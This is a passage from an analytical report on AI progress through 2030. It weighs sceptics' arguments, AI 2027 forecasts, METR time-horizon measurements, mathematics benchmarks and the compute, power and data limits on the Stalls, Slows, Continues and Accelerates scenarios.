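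Ord focuses more on the kind of discovery that AI still needs. In the conversation with Wiblin, he allows that a long series of small adjustments to current designs might be enough, in which case progress could be explosive. But AI might instead need rare new concepts like connectionism, the idea of building intelligence from networks of simple units. By July 2026 he had seen no sign that AI could produce such ideas, but he did not rule out that it soon would.

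Hobbs and colleagues respond that algorithms have improved quickly since 2012. They therefore think it reasonable to expect further innovations on the scale of the transformer within five years, and they consider at least some advances likely. Ord's own history of the field supports their view. He writes that reasoning training kept progress going after the growth of pretraining had stalled, so the most recent shortage of ideas did not last long.

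### Investors or the public withdraw

The remaining argument is about whether investors will keep funding AI. Marcus argued in *The great Generative AI unraveling* (November 2026) that they were finally losing patience. He reasoned that AI companies use similar methods and data, so none of them can keep a lead. They compete on price while training costs rise, and profits remain elusive. He took that autumn's fall in technology shares as a sign that the bubble was bursting. He also warned that many AI companies relied on financing from the chipmaker Nvidia, which might not continue.

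Marcus concedes that high valuations lasted much longer than he expected and that the technology may be improving, though perhaps not fast enough to justify the trillions invested.

Others share his doubts about the returns. According to Constantin, the AI100 panel found no economic effect from AI in national statistics or company returns, and concluded that it "is not yet paying its way". Slashdot's *AI Delivers 'Zero Financial Payoff' To Most Companies, Economist Says* (2026) quotes the chief economist of the asset manager Apollo, who reached a similar verdict on American companies outside the technology industry. Both verdicts concern profit and productivity, and a very capable system can fail to earn money while companies work out how to use it. Poor returns slow the technology only if they lead developers to spend less on new models.

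Public resistance could also slow AI progress. In November 2026, American voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Developers can build elsewhere, so a few dozen local defeats delay construction more than they prevent it, but the margin suggests that opposition could spread.

As evidence against a stall or slowdown, Hobbs and colleagues cite the enormous spending by the largest American technology companies on data centres, which suggests that those companies expect further scaling to pay off. They concede that some of the capacity may be for serving existing customers. Heavy spending is weak evidence in any case, because it also happens in bubbles.

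A collapse in funding is still the most plausible route to the Stalls scenario, because it would set back pretraining, reasoning training and the search for new algorithms at the same time. But the existing data centres would remain, and researchers could keep using them to improve algorithms, so a crash might well produce Slows instead.

### What the sceptics do and do not predict

In the works described here, Ord, Marcus and the AI100 panel do not predict that AI will level off by 2030, as it does in the Stalls scenario. Ord's median date for transformative AI, which he defines as AI capable of taking over the world and of at least doubling the pace of science, is 2038. His 80% range runs from about three years to more than a century away. If he splits the remaining 20% evenly between earlier and later dates, he gives roughly a one-in-ten chance that such AI arrives by mid-2029.

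In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) argued that pure scaling had failed to produce artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most kinds of work. That could be true in the Continues scenario as well as in Slows, because AI in 2030 still falls short of people in important ways in both.

The experts Hobbs and colleagues consulted had expectations for 2030 that matched the Slows and Continues scenarios. Some considered a halt plausible, which is weaker than expecting one. Some also expected slow progress up to 2030 and human-level AI in a later decade, so expecting Slows doesn't require believing in a permanent limit.

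Slow adoption is a separate prediction from slow progress in capability. Ord told Wiblin that even a superintelligent system might enter the economy like a brilliant new graduate, without the experience, relationships and trust that senior jobs require. He guessed it could take between six months and 20 years to catch up, depending on the job. AI could therefore change more workplaces by 2030 in the Stalls scenario, if companies adopt existing systems quickly, than in the Continues scenario, if companies hesitate.

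## The case that progress continues or accelerates

In the Continues scenario, by 2030 a manager can give an AI system a software project that would take a person about a month, set the goal and limits, and leave it to work. Hobbs and colleagues describe systems that answer questions accurately in any expert field, outclass professionals at many kinds of structured reasoning and have lasting relationships with several people. Robots also work outside factories and warehouses, doing some jobs in changing surroundings, including some that involve dealing with people. AI is still notably worse at solving problems in physical or complicated social settings than in purely digital ones.

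In the Accelerates scenario, AI needs much less direction. It works towards broad strategic goals, revises them when circumstances change, and handles digital work of any length or complexity. It also learns continuously on the job, whereas AI in the Continues scenario relies on regular retraining for a similar effect. Robots do complex work in many industries, but mostly lag behind people outside the roles they were designed for.

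The Continues scenario requires either that larger models and more reasoning training keep improving AI, or that new algorithms arrive as often as they have in the past. The Accelerates scenario requires both, along with a growing contribution from AI to its own development. A technical breakthrough could bring about either scenario even if the public turned against AI.

Some of the historical parallels fit better than others. Moore's law held for five decades, so steady exponential growth can last ten times longer than the Continues scenario requires. DNA sequencing became cheaper at an accelerating rate because new sequencing methods replaced old ones. This is a precedent for breakthroughs, but not for a technology that speeds up its own development, since sequencing machines did not design their successors.

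### From forgetful AI to superintelligence

The "progress continues" scenario has two variants. In "forgetful AI", the AI scores one level lower than in the main scenario on memory, problem solving and social interaction. It can carry out tasks with many steps and produce useful creative work, but it tends to fail when a task requires it to retain information that was not in its training data. In "digital-only AI", the AI is weaker at robotics and at making sense of complex real-world scenes. An accountancy firm would be affected more by forgetful AI, which would keep forgetting its clients, than by digital-only AI, which might differ little from the main scenario for the firm's work.

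Hobbs and colleagues call the two variants of Accelerates speculative. The first is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term with many definitions. They define it as AI at level 5 on all nine scales, so it differs from the main scenario only in the two physical scores, which rise from 4 to 5.

In the superintelligence variant, AI scores above 5 on the seven non-physical scales and exactly 5 on the two physical ones. On these indicators, AGI and superintelligence therefore have equally capable robots and differ only in their non-physical abilities. The indicators can't measure the size of that difference, because the scales stop at 5 and nobody has described a level 6. Hobbs and colleagues instead say that a superintelligent system might do the same intellectual work as people but faster, more accurately or on a larger scale, or might do kinds of intellectual work that people cannot do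 at all.

By the first of those standards, the AI in the main Accelerates scenario is already partly superintelligent. It outclasses experts in almost all forms of reasoning and finishes tasks much faster than they do. A government that prepared for Accelerates but dismissed superintelligence as science fiction would be relying on a very small difference between the two.

### Several drivers at once

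The case for Continues is that AI progress has several sources, all of which developers already know how to exploit. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, names four: pretraining, reinforcement learning, the compute a model uses while reasoning, and agent scaffolding. Scaffolding is the software around a model that lets it use tools, keep notes, divide up a job or have one agent check another's work. In March 2025, Todd argued that all four would keep working through 2028, and by October 2026 they still were.

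Pretraining has the longest record, with gains across many orders of magnitude of compute. Reasoning training and longer thinking have so far produced gains across compute increases of 100-fold or more. Further gains from these methods require chips, data, electricity and money, but no new ideas.

Having several drivers also means that one can compensate when another weakens. GPT-5 may be an example. OpenAI has not disclosed how much compute it used to train the model, but it charged the same for GPT-5's output as for GPT-4o's, which may mean that GPT-5 was not much larger. GPT-5 nevertheless scored 99.6% on a high-school mathematics competition on which GPT-4o had scored 42%. Its 80% time horizon for software was 26 minutes, compared with two minutes for GPT-4o. If the models were of similar size, most of that improvement came from something other than scaling up pretraining. (Prices are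 weak evidence of size, as Hobbs and colleagues point out, because companies also set them to win customers.)

Smaller inventions also contribute to progress. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to make a model better at following instructions, and people preferred its answers to those of a predecessor 100 times larger. Between 2022 and 2024, the cost of running a model that matched GPT-3.5 on a test of language understanding fell 280-fold.

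Suppose each of the four drivers has a 70% chance of lasting until 2030, independently of the others. The chance that all four fail is then 0.3<sup>4</sup>, or less than 1%, but the chance that all four last is only 0.7<sup>4</sup>, or 24%. The argument from four drivers is therefore much stronger against Stalls than against Slows. If one or two drivers failed, progress would continue, but it would keep its pace only if the others sped up.

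All four drivers use compute, and reasoning training starts from a pretrained model, so a shortage of chips or money would weaken them together. Progress from 2020 to 2025 also came partly from a new idea, reasoning training, so existing methods may be enough for further progress but not for five more years at the same pace.

Hobbs and colleagues give two reasons to doubt the Continues scenario: more compute may stop producing gains, and AI's weaknesses in continual learning, self-monitoring, problem solving and creativity may persist even if researchers find new methods. The second reason is less damaging than it looks, because if AI kept completing longer software tasks while its memory stayed poor, the result would be the forgetful variant of Continues, not a slowdown.

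### AI that helps to build AI

The case for the Accelerates scenario begins with the observation that AI research is largely the kind of work AI is good at. Researchers think of a change to a model, write the code, run an experiment, interpret the result and decide what to try next. If AI speeds up any of these steps, the next model arrives sooner, and that model can speed up more of them. Once AI does most of the steps, how fast people work no longer determines how fast research advances.

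Hobbs and colleagues describe three ways AI could contribute to further AI progress. It could discover better algorithms by itself, help engineers test their own ideas faster, or produce practice material for training later models to reason. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is an early example of the first. Its language models propose many candidate algorithms, a program scores them, and the models then produce variations on the best ones. AlphaEvolve has improved several algorithms used in AI systems. Like reasoning training, it works only where a program can distinguish good answers from bad ones.

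*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known account of where accelerating AI progress could lead. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project, the group behind it. In the story, AI at a fictional company called OpenBrain takes over programming and then research, advancing from fully automated coding to superintelligence within 2027. The story has two endings, one in which the race continues and one in which developers slow down.

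People call both *AI 2027* and the OECD study scenarios, but Kokotajlo and colleagues say they aimed for predictive accuracy in *AI 2027*, so it is partly a forecast and can turn out wrong. They considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, but their median dates were somewhat later, so critics who treat the title as a firm prediction misread it.

### The dates of the AI 2027 authors

The group's forecasts use three milestones:

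- An **automated coder** is an AI so good that a leading company would sooner dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- A **superhuman AI researcher** is good enough that a company would choose AI researchers alone over the best human researchers without AI.
- A **top-expert-dominating AI** is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The median dates for the automated coder moved earlier twice in 2026, as the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, record:

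| Forecast | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland | Brendan Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | None |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | None |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

When *AI 2027* came out, Lifland's median for a similar but slightly harder milestone was 2030. He then moved his forecast later before moving it earlier. The forecasts are also very uncertain. In August, Lifland's 80% range for the automated coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

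A simple calculation in the August update shows how such dates arise. It starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers, and assumes that the gain (uplift minus 1) grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put the uplift at 2, the doubling time of the gain at five months and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19:

log<sub>2</sub>(19) ≈ 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months

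That gives May 2028. If the uplift in August had been only 1.2, the gain would have needed about 6.6 doublings, and the date would have been May 2029. If the gain doubled every ten months instead of every five, the date would have been early 2030. The growth rate therefore has a large effect on the date, and it is harder to measure than the uplift. Kokotajlo's own median was earlier than May 2028 because he relied mainly on a fuller model, in which automation also speeds up the research.

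In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. They put the chance of a top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35–65%. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50%. They moved their forecasts earlier mainly because METR estimated that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI.

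The November forecast deserves less confidence than its authors' agreement might suggest. They published it in a hurry, warned of possible errors in the modelling and could not settle why their August model had not predicted such a speed-up. Their methods gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028, but several depend on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's reports about its own work. If that evidence overstates the speed-up, most of the methods will be wrong in the same direction.

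The forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development substantially, though Lifland and colleagues urge companies and governments to do so. If that happens, a later date would not prove them wrong.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but thinks some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, even without a deliberate slowdown.

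All these dates are early by the OECD's standards. The study's main projection for Accelerates has the software horizon passing one month in 2029. A superhuman AI researcher in 2027 would fit better with the version in which each doubling comes 30% faster than the last.

### What laboratory leaders expect

The heads of the largest AI companies broadly expect rapid progress. By April 2025, the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years, as Kokotajlo and colleagues noted. Sam Altman of OpenAI has since said that the company has an internal goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028, though he acknowledged that it may miss that goal.

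Anthropic has gone further and predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, which predates METR's estimate, put the chance of this at about 6%, using a stricter definition than Anthropic's.

These leaders see unreleased models and internal results, so their views reflect information that outsiders lack. They also need to raise money and recruit staff, and predictions of imminent AGI help with both. Altman's date is a target, so it is weaker evidence than a forecast. Even so, Todd judges that company leaders have recently been only a little too optimistic.

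### Feedback against rising difficulty

People who expect the Continues scenario can accept that AI speeds up AI research. They disagree with those who expect Accelerates about whether AI's help grows faster than the remaining problems get harder. Hobbs and colleagues list diminishing returns to research among their reasons to doubt Accelerates.

The disagreement fits into one fraction. Suppose that each doubling of the time horizon takes d times as much research as the previous one, while the speed of research rises by a factor of s. Each doubling then takes

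r = d / s

times as long as the one before. This is the same r that separates the OECD's projections: 1.3 in Slows, 1 in Continues and 0.9 in Accelerates.

If each doubling takes 20% more research than the last, the speed of research has to rise by 20% per doubling to keep progress at the same pace, as in the Continues scenario. For Accelerates, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the last, it has to rise by a third (1.2 / 0.9). If it doesn't rise at all, each doubling takes 20% longer, which is close to Slows. AI could therefore help researchers greatly and still only keep progress at its old pace, especially if compute and research staff grew more slowly.

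One reason s might stay low is that experiments need compute, and a thousand automated researchers are of limited use if they have to queue for the same chips. *AI 2027* replies that better researchers get more out of the chips they have. It argues that, since algorithms account for about half of recent AI progress, making algorithmic progress ten times faster would speed up AI progress fivefold even if compute stopped growing.

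The result depends heavily on the assumption that algorithms supply half of the gains. Hobbs and colleagues cite an estimate that they supplied only 5–40% between 2012 and 2023. On those shares, a tenfold speed-up in algorithmic progress would give between half and four times the old pace if compute stopped growing, and about 1.5 to 4.6 times if compute kept growing as before. The "accelerates" scenario is possible across the second range, but 1.5 times the old pace is far from an explosion.

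The pace of AI progress also depends heavily on research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running, because good choices save compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland disagree about what happens after coding is automated, mostly because they expect AI's research taste to improve at different rates. Lifland explained for the AI Futures Project that his median estimate of this rate was 2.1 and Kokotajlo's was 3.0. Using 2.1 instead of 3.0 in Kokotajlo's version of their model increased the time from automated coding to superintelligence from 1 year to 1.75 years.

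The group's August model also included a delay that simpler accounts leave out. A better training algorithm has no effect on a model's abilities until someone uses it to train a new model, which makes very fast take-offs less likely. In the AI Futures Project's longer account of the update, Lifland added that a shortage of suitable data might slow progress further. Halstead allowed for research steps that must happen one after another, however many AI researchers are available.

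Hobbs and colleagues have other doubts about Accelerates. Reasoning training may not carry over to unfamiliar tasks, and in one trial AI tools failed to speed up expert programmers. They also wrote that AI lagged in finding the creative solutions to new problems that research requires. That last objection is now much weaker. Todd reports that by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics. It also seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in the field.

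Their doubt about continual learning is harder to dismiss. A mathematical problem can be stated precisely and others can check the proof, but a research programme lasts for years and depends on what its members learned from failed experiments. Retraining and good notes might adequately replace that experience. If not, the Accelerates scenario would require a new invention, and nobody can predict when that will happen.

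## How AI progress since 2025 compares with the four scenarios

Hobbs and colleagues stopped collecting information in October 2025, so more than a year of later results is now available to check their projections against. The software time horizon allows the most exact check, because METR kept measuring it and the OECD formulas for software give a value for any month up to 2030.

### METR's measurements since GPT-5

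METR adds models to its web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* as it tests them. Early in 2026 it also changed its tasks and re-estimated several older models, so GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 have two figures each. The table gives the 50% horizon in hours, with the 95% interval in brackets.

| Model | Added by METR | First set of tasks | Second set of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
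| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.3 (1.1–4.7) | 3.6 (2.0–8.0) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4.8 (1.8–21) | 5.3 (2.8–12) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | 12 (5.3–66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | – | 16 or more |

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting, which lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 includes this correction, but the figures for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 predate it and are probably a little high. Mythos Preview reached the limit of what METR's tasks could measure, and METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

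METR therefore built a third set. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published the first results on 20 November. The new set includes tasks that would take people far longer, along with open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. (The models did worse on tasks that call for judgement.)

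### When AI passed the Stalls ceiling

The Stalls scenario's ceiling for software is 274 minutes, twice GPT-5's time horizon. METR measured Opus 4.5 at 289 minutes and listed the result more than six weeks before the OECD paper came out, so on those numbers AI had already passed that ceiling.

The margin was only 15 minutes, though, and the second set of tasks reversed the result. METR's new estimates were 55% higher for GPT-5 but only 11% higher for Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5's horizon is now 320 minutes, less than the 428 minutes that would be double GPT-5's.

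Opus 4.6 was the first model to exceed the new ceiling, with a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. Without the public tasks, which make up about 15% of METR's total, its horizon drops to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost exactly the ceiling. Most of the difference comes from a few AI research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did much better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on them, and METR thinks the high scores are legitimate.

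Counting the long tasks that a model solves avoids the curve-fitting. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR had 19 software engineering tasks that it thought would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. Together with the later results for Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra, this is strong evidence that AI has passed the Stalls scenario's ceiling for software.

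### What the scenarios give for November 2026

GPT-5 came out 15 months before November 2026. In the Continues scenario the horizon doubles every seven months, so 15 months hold 2.14 doublings:

137 × 2<sup>2.14</sup> ≈ 605 minutes, or about 10 hours

The formulas with changing doubling times give 1.9 doublings for Slows and 2.3 for Accelerates. The second column below starts from the 137 minutes that Hobbs and colleagues used. The third starts from METR's revised figure of 214 minutes, which allows a fairer comparison with recent models.

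| Scenario | Horizon in November 2026, from 137 minutes | From 214 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Stalls | 4.6 hours | 7.1 hours |
| Slows | 8.5 hours | 13 hours |
| Continues | 10 hours | 16 hours |
| Accelerates | 11 hours | 17 hours |

Starting the clock in October 2025, as for the 2030 figures, would lower the last three rows by roughly 15–20%.

No measurement could yet distinguish Slows, Continues and Accelerates. The highest of the three projections is only about 30% above the lowest, while METR's intervals often extend a factor of two in each direction. The projections are this close because they all begin with the same seven-month doubling and have had only eight months since then to diverge. Two intervals that wide stop overlapping only when the projections differ by a factor of four. Continues and Accelerates differ by that much in late 2028, and Slows and Continues in early 2029.

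The measured value is about 40 hours, or one working week, which is more than twice the highest figure in the table. The comparison is approximate because the 40 hours come from the third set of tasks and the 214 minutes from the second. The result would match the Accelerates projection if METR were overestimating the newest models' horizons by a factor of 2.3 relative to GPT-5's, which is possible.

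### Faster than expected, but is it accelerating?

A horizon above the Accelerates projection could mean that progress is speeding up, or that the projection started from too slow a rate. METR's data mostly support the second explanation. The seven-month doubling time covers the whole period from 2019 to 2025. From 2024 onwards, METR calculated a doubling time of 109 days, or 3.6 months, on its first set of tasks and 89 days on its second. The doubling time reported in November 2026 is again 3.6 months.

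If each doubling had taken 10% less time than the one before, as in Accelerates, the doubling time would have fallen from 3.6 months to about 2.4 after four doublings. The reported rates show no such fall. But they come from three different sets of tasks, and averages over several years can hide a recent change, so the data do not rule out a modest acceleration.

For software, the best match is the Continues scenario with a doubling time about half as long as Hobbs and colleagues assumed. If that rate held, AI's horizon would reach a month of full-time work in mid-2027. It would pass 730 hours, which the study counts as a month, in early 2028, about a year earlier than in the Accelerates projection.

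Forecasters who followed METR's data closely also underestimated the pace. In January 2026 Cotra expected the longest time horizon at the end of the year to be about 24 hours, and she gave a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40. She joined METR and raised her guess to over 100 hours after the Opus 4.6 result. The November figure is at the top of her first range but well below her second guess.

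### How reliable time horizons are

Errors in the horizons matter less to the scenarios than errors in their growth rate. If METR overestimated every task length by 50%, every horizon would be 50% too long, but the doubling time would still be correct. An error that affects long tasks more than short ones is worse, because it changes the apparent rate of progress.

METR's data is weakest for long tasks. The second set had 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those and estimated the rest. According to Faisal, human times in the third set are mostly estimates too. METR thinks that 80% of its estimated lengths are within a factor of four of the true value, and that the longest ones are likely too high, since extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. A rough correction would shorten the best models' horizons by about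 30%, but METR cannot rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%.

The choice of tasks also affects the measured growth rate. When METR switched from its first set of tasks to its second, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, though the models were largely the same.

The curve-fitting can give odd results as well. METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizons as if it had solved every task shorter than 15 minutes. The better record almost doubled its 80% horizon but lowered its 50% horizon from 12 hours to nine. Failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve slope more gently, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. Removing those failures makes the curve steeper. Other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%.

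Some corrections would lengthen the horizons. METR calculates human times from successful attempts only. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found that accounting for people's failed attempts raises horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference in speed between people would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

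ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people. If it had, those tasks would seem shorter than they are for an ordinary professional, and the newest models would be better than their horizons suggest. That would partly offset METR's tendency to overestimate the length of the longest tasks.

### Does a longer task mean a harder one?

METR assumes that each doubling of task length makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested this assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They used item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates test-takers' ability and the questions' difficulty together. They also let difficulty rise with task length along a flexible curve (a spline) instead of a straight line.

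The curve was nearly flat for tasks that take a person between two and 30 minutes. Half-hour tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks of a few minutes, so moving from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with length. GPT-5 was already past 30 minutes, so the flat stretch does not affect the comparison with the scenarios.

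Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend. When they rated each system's ability directly, without converting it into minutes, the rescaled ratings almost matched METR's published curve. They are concerned that, for tasks longer than the existing ones, the curve of difficulty against task length could flatten again. AI would then gain many hours of horizon with little real improvement. If that happened between 10 and 40 hours, the November result would overstate the progress made in 2026.

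Very long tasks raise a further problem, because people can usually divide them up. METR does not count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task. Cotra points out that many software projects lasting months are collections of shorter jobs, so a team of AI agents that could each handle 80-hour tasks might make steady progress on projects of any size. She thinks this probably won't fully work, since the people on a project benefit from understanding the whole project. But it could work for many projects, and a government would then learn little about what AI can do from a horizon measured in months.

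The 50% success rate is also easy to misread. An AI's repeated attempts at a task usually have the same result, so retrying a failed task works less often than the rate suggests. In METR's data, all of an AI's attempts at a task had the same result 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A company that gives AI such work needs to know which of these groups a task belongs to, and the horizon doesn't show this.

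Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects more broadly that horizons are far shorter on the work people actually give to AI. He used data that OpenAI and Google published on their own internal use of AI. In Faisal's summary, the 80% horizon for this work was about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. GPT-5's 80% horizon on METR's tasks was 26 minutes a year earlier.

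In Naam's most striking comparison, forecast horizons exceed real ones 33-fold at OpenAI and 41-fold at Google. The forecasts are extrapolations from a general index of AI ability, not METR's own measurements, so the comparison doesn't show that METR mismeasured its tasks. His evidence on growth matters more for the scenarios. Between June and October 2026, the horizon on OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's trend would suggest. If this slower growth continued, AI could follow the Continues scenario on METR's tasks and the Slows scenario on workplace tasks.

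### Mathematics and general ability

Scores in mathematics rose even more sharply. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult, unpublished problems that Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians, with answers a program can check. Hobbs and colleagues put AI's 2025 score at 20%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the second version of Tier 4, the hardest part of the test. The two scores may cover different problems, but the change of version could hardly explain such a large increase, because the later score is for the hardest tier.

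GPT-6 Astra also helped solve long-standing open problems before its release. In the Slows scenario, AI is at a researcher's level in well-structured mathematics by 2030, so AI reached the scenario's end point in this field about four years early. FrontierMath scores are now too close to the maximum to show a slowdown.

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale so that it does not depend on any one test. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives overall scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. By this measure, GPT-6 Astra led in mathematics, but Fable 5.1 led in software engineering by 167 to 164. A stall at one company or in one field might therefore not show up in the best overall score.

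The index is harder to interpret than a time horizon because its points don't correspond to anything outside the tests. A high score also doesn't guarantee good work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested the two highest-scoring models and four others on tasks from Epoch AI's staff, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

Epoch AI separately analysed several measures of AI progress and found that progress had sped up on three of them, mostly in programming and mathematics. It found no speed-up on WeirdML V2, a test in which models work without external tools. Developers may have trained models less for that kind of work, or there may be too little early data to detect a change. The speed-up in programming and mathematics fits METR's finding of faster growth since 2024. Neither result shows that progress has kept speeding up since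 then.

Computer use provides some evidence from outside those two fields. In the Stalls scenario, AI can manage computer tasks that take a person three minutes. On the Continues trend, that length doubles every four months and reaches about 24 minutes by November 2026. In OpenAI's simulations on OSWorld 2.0, a newer version of the benchmark that Hobbs and colleagues used, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% and spent roughly 40 minutes on each task. The scenario figures measure how long a task takes a person, so they can't be compared directly with the AI's working time, and AI can be slower than a person at operating a screen. Still, tasks that take an AI 40 minutes would probably take a person well over three minutes.

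### A plateau could still come later

The results since 2025 rule out a stall at the 2025 level in software and mathematics, and make one unlikely in computer use. They don't measure progress on the two physical scales, where AI could still be at its 2025 level. Progress could also still plateau later, which Hobbs and colleagues allow for.

If software horizons plateaued later, at 40 hours, AI in 2030 would be closer to the study's projection for Slows (58 hours) than to its projection for Stalls (4 hours 34 minutes). One more doubling would take horizons past the Slows projection.

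Progress would also exceed the study's numbers if it slowed gradually from its current pace. If the next doubling took 3.6 months and each later one took 30% longer than the last, as in the Slows scenario, the horizon would double almost six more times by mid-2030. It would reach about 2,200 hours, which is more than a year of full-time work and nearly four times the Continues projection. The study's task lengths for 2030 are therefore now a poor guide to progress in software, and changes in the doubling time are a better one.

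A stall would be easier to detect than a slowdown. At the current pace the horizon grows about tenfold in a year, so a year without growth would stand out despite METR's wide intervals, provided METR had tasks long enough to measure the horizon. In the gradual slowdown just described, the horizon would still grow about sixfold in the first year, and METR could not reliably distinguish that from tenfold growth.

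## Whether computing power, data and money can keep growing

The fast progress that METR has measured since 2024 takes chips, electricity, data and money. In the Continues scenario, developers' supply of these keeps growing at roughly the old rate. In the Slows scenario, developers run short of one of these resources, or investors stop paying.

According to Hobbs and colleagues, training compute for frontier models has grown about fourfold a year, while its cost has grown 2.8-fold and its power draw 2.3-fold. At those rates, cost rises about 170-fold and power 64-fold over five years. Cost and power grow more slowly than compute because chips keep improving. But each further gain in performance takes a steep increase in compute, so a developer whose budget stopped growing would soon see much smaller gains.

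### A run 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's

For its outlook to 2030, the study relies on Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030*, which Jaime Sevilla and colleagues wrote in 2024. They concluded that a training run of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, so the run would be 10,000 times larger, a jump as big as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. At fourfold growth, that takes

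log(10,000) / log(4) = 4 / 0.602 ≈ 6.6 years

Counting from GPT-4's release in March 2023, the trend gets there in late 2029.

Epoch AI worked out the power such a run would need from Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta trained in 2024 on 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. With cooling and supporting hardware, each chip needs up to 1,700 watts, so the whole cluster needed about 27 megawatts. The run in 2030 would be 5,000 times larger than Meta's, but Epoch AI expected three changes to hold down its power demand:

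- Chips will do about four times as much work per watt.
- Developers will train with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which roughly halves the energy needed.
- Training will last three times as long.

Together these cut the power by a factor of 24. The run then needs about 208 times (5,000 / 24) Meta's 27 megawatts, or 5.6 gigawatts, which Epoch AI rounds to 6. All data centres in the United States drew about 20 gigawatts in 2024, and a large aluminium smelter draws about one.

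The last of the three changes only spreads the same energy over more months. If training runs stayed as short as they were in 2024, the power needed would be about 17 gigawatts. In *Power demands of frontier AI training*, a later analysis with the American research institute EPRI, Epoch AI expects the largest runs of 2030 to draw 4–16 gigawatts, a range that reflects this kind of uncertainty. It estimates that all American AI data centres together had a capacity of about 5 gigawatts at the time of writing.

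Power is one of four limits that Sevilla and colleagues examined. The table gives the largest run that each would allow in 2030.

| Limit | Expected supply in 2030 | Largest run, as a multiple of GPT-4's compute |
|---|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 1–5 gigawatts | 500–15,000 |
| Power across a network of sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 1,000–100,000 |
| Chips | The equivalent of 20–400 million H100s | 5,000–250,000 |
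| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens (words or parts of words) | 3,000–10 million |
| Delays within training | – | 150,000–5 million |

The delays arise because each adjustment of a model's parameters has to finish before the next can start. Extra chips can process more data at each step, but beyond a certain point this stops shortening the training run.

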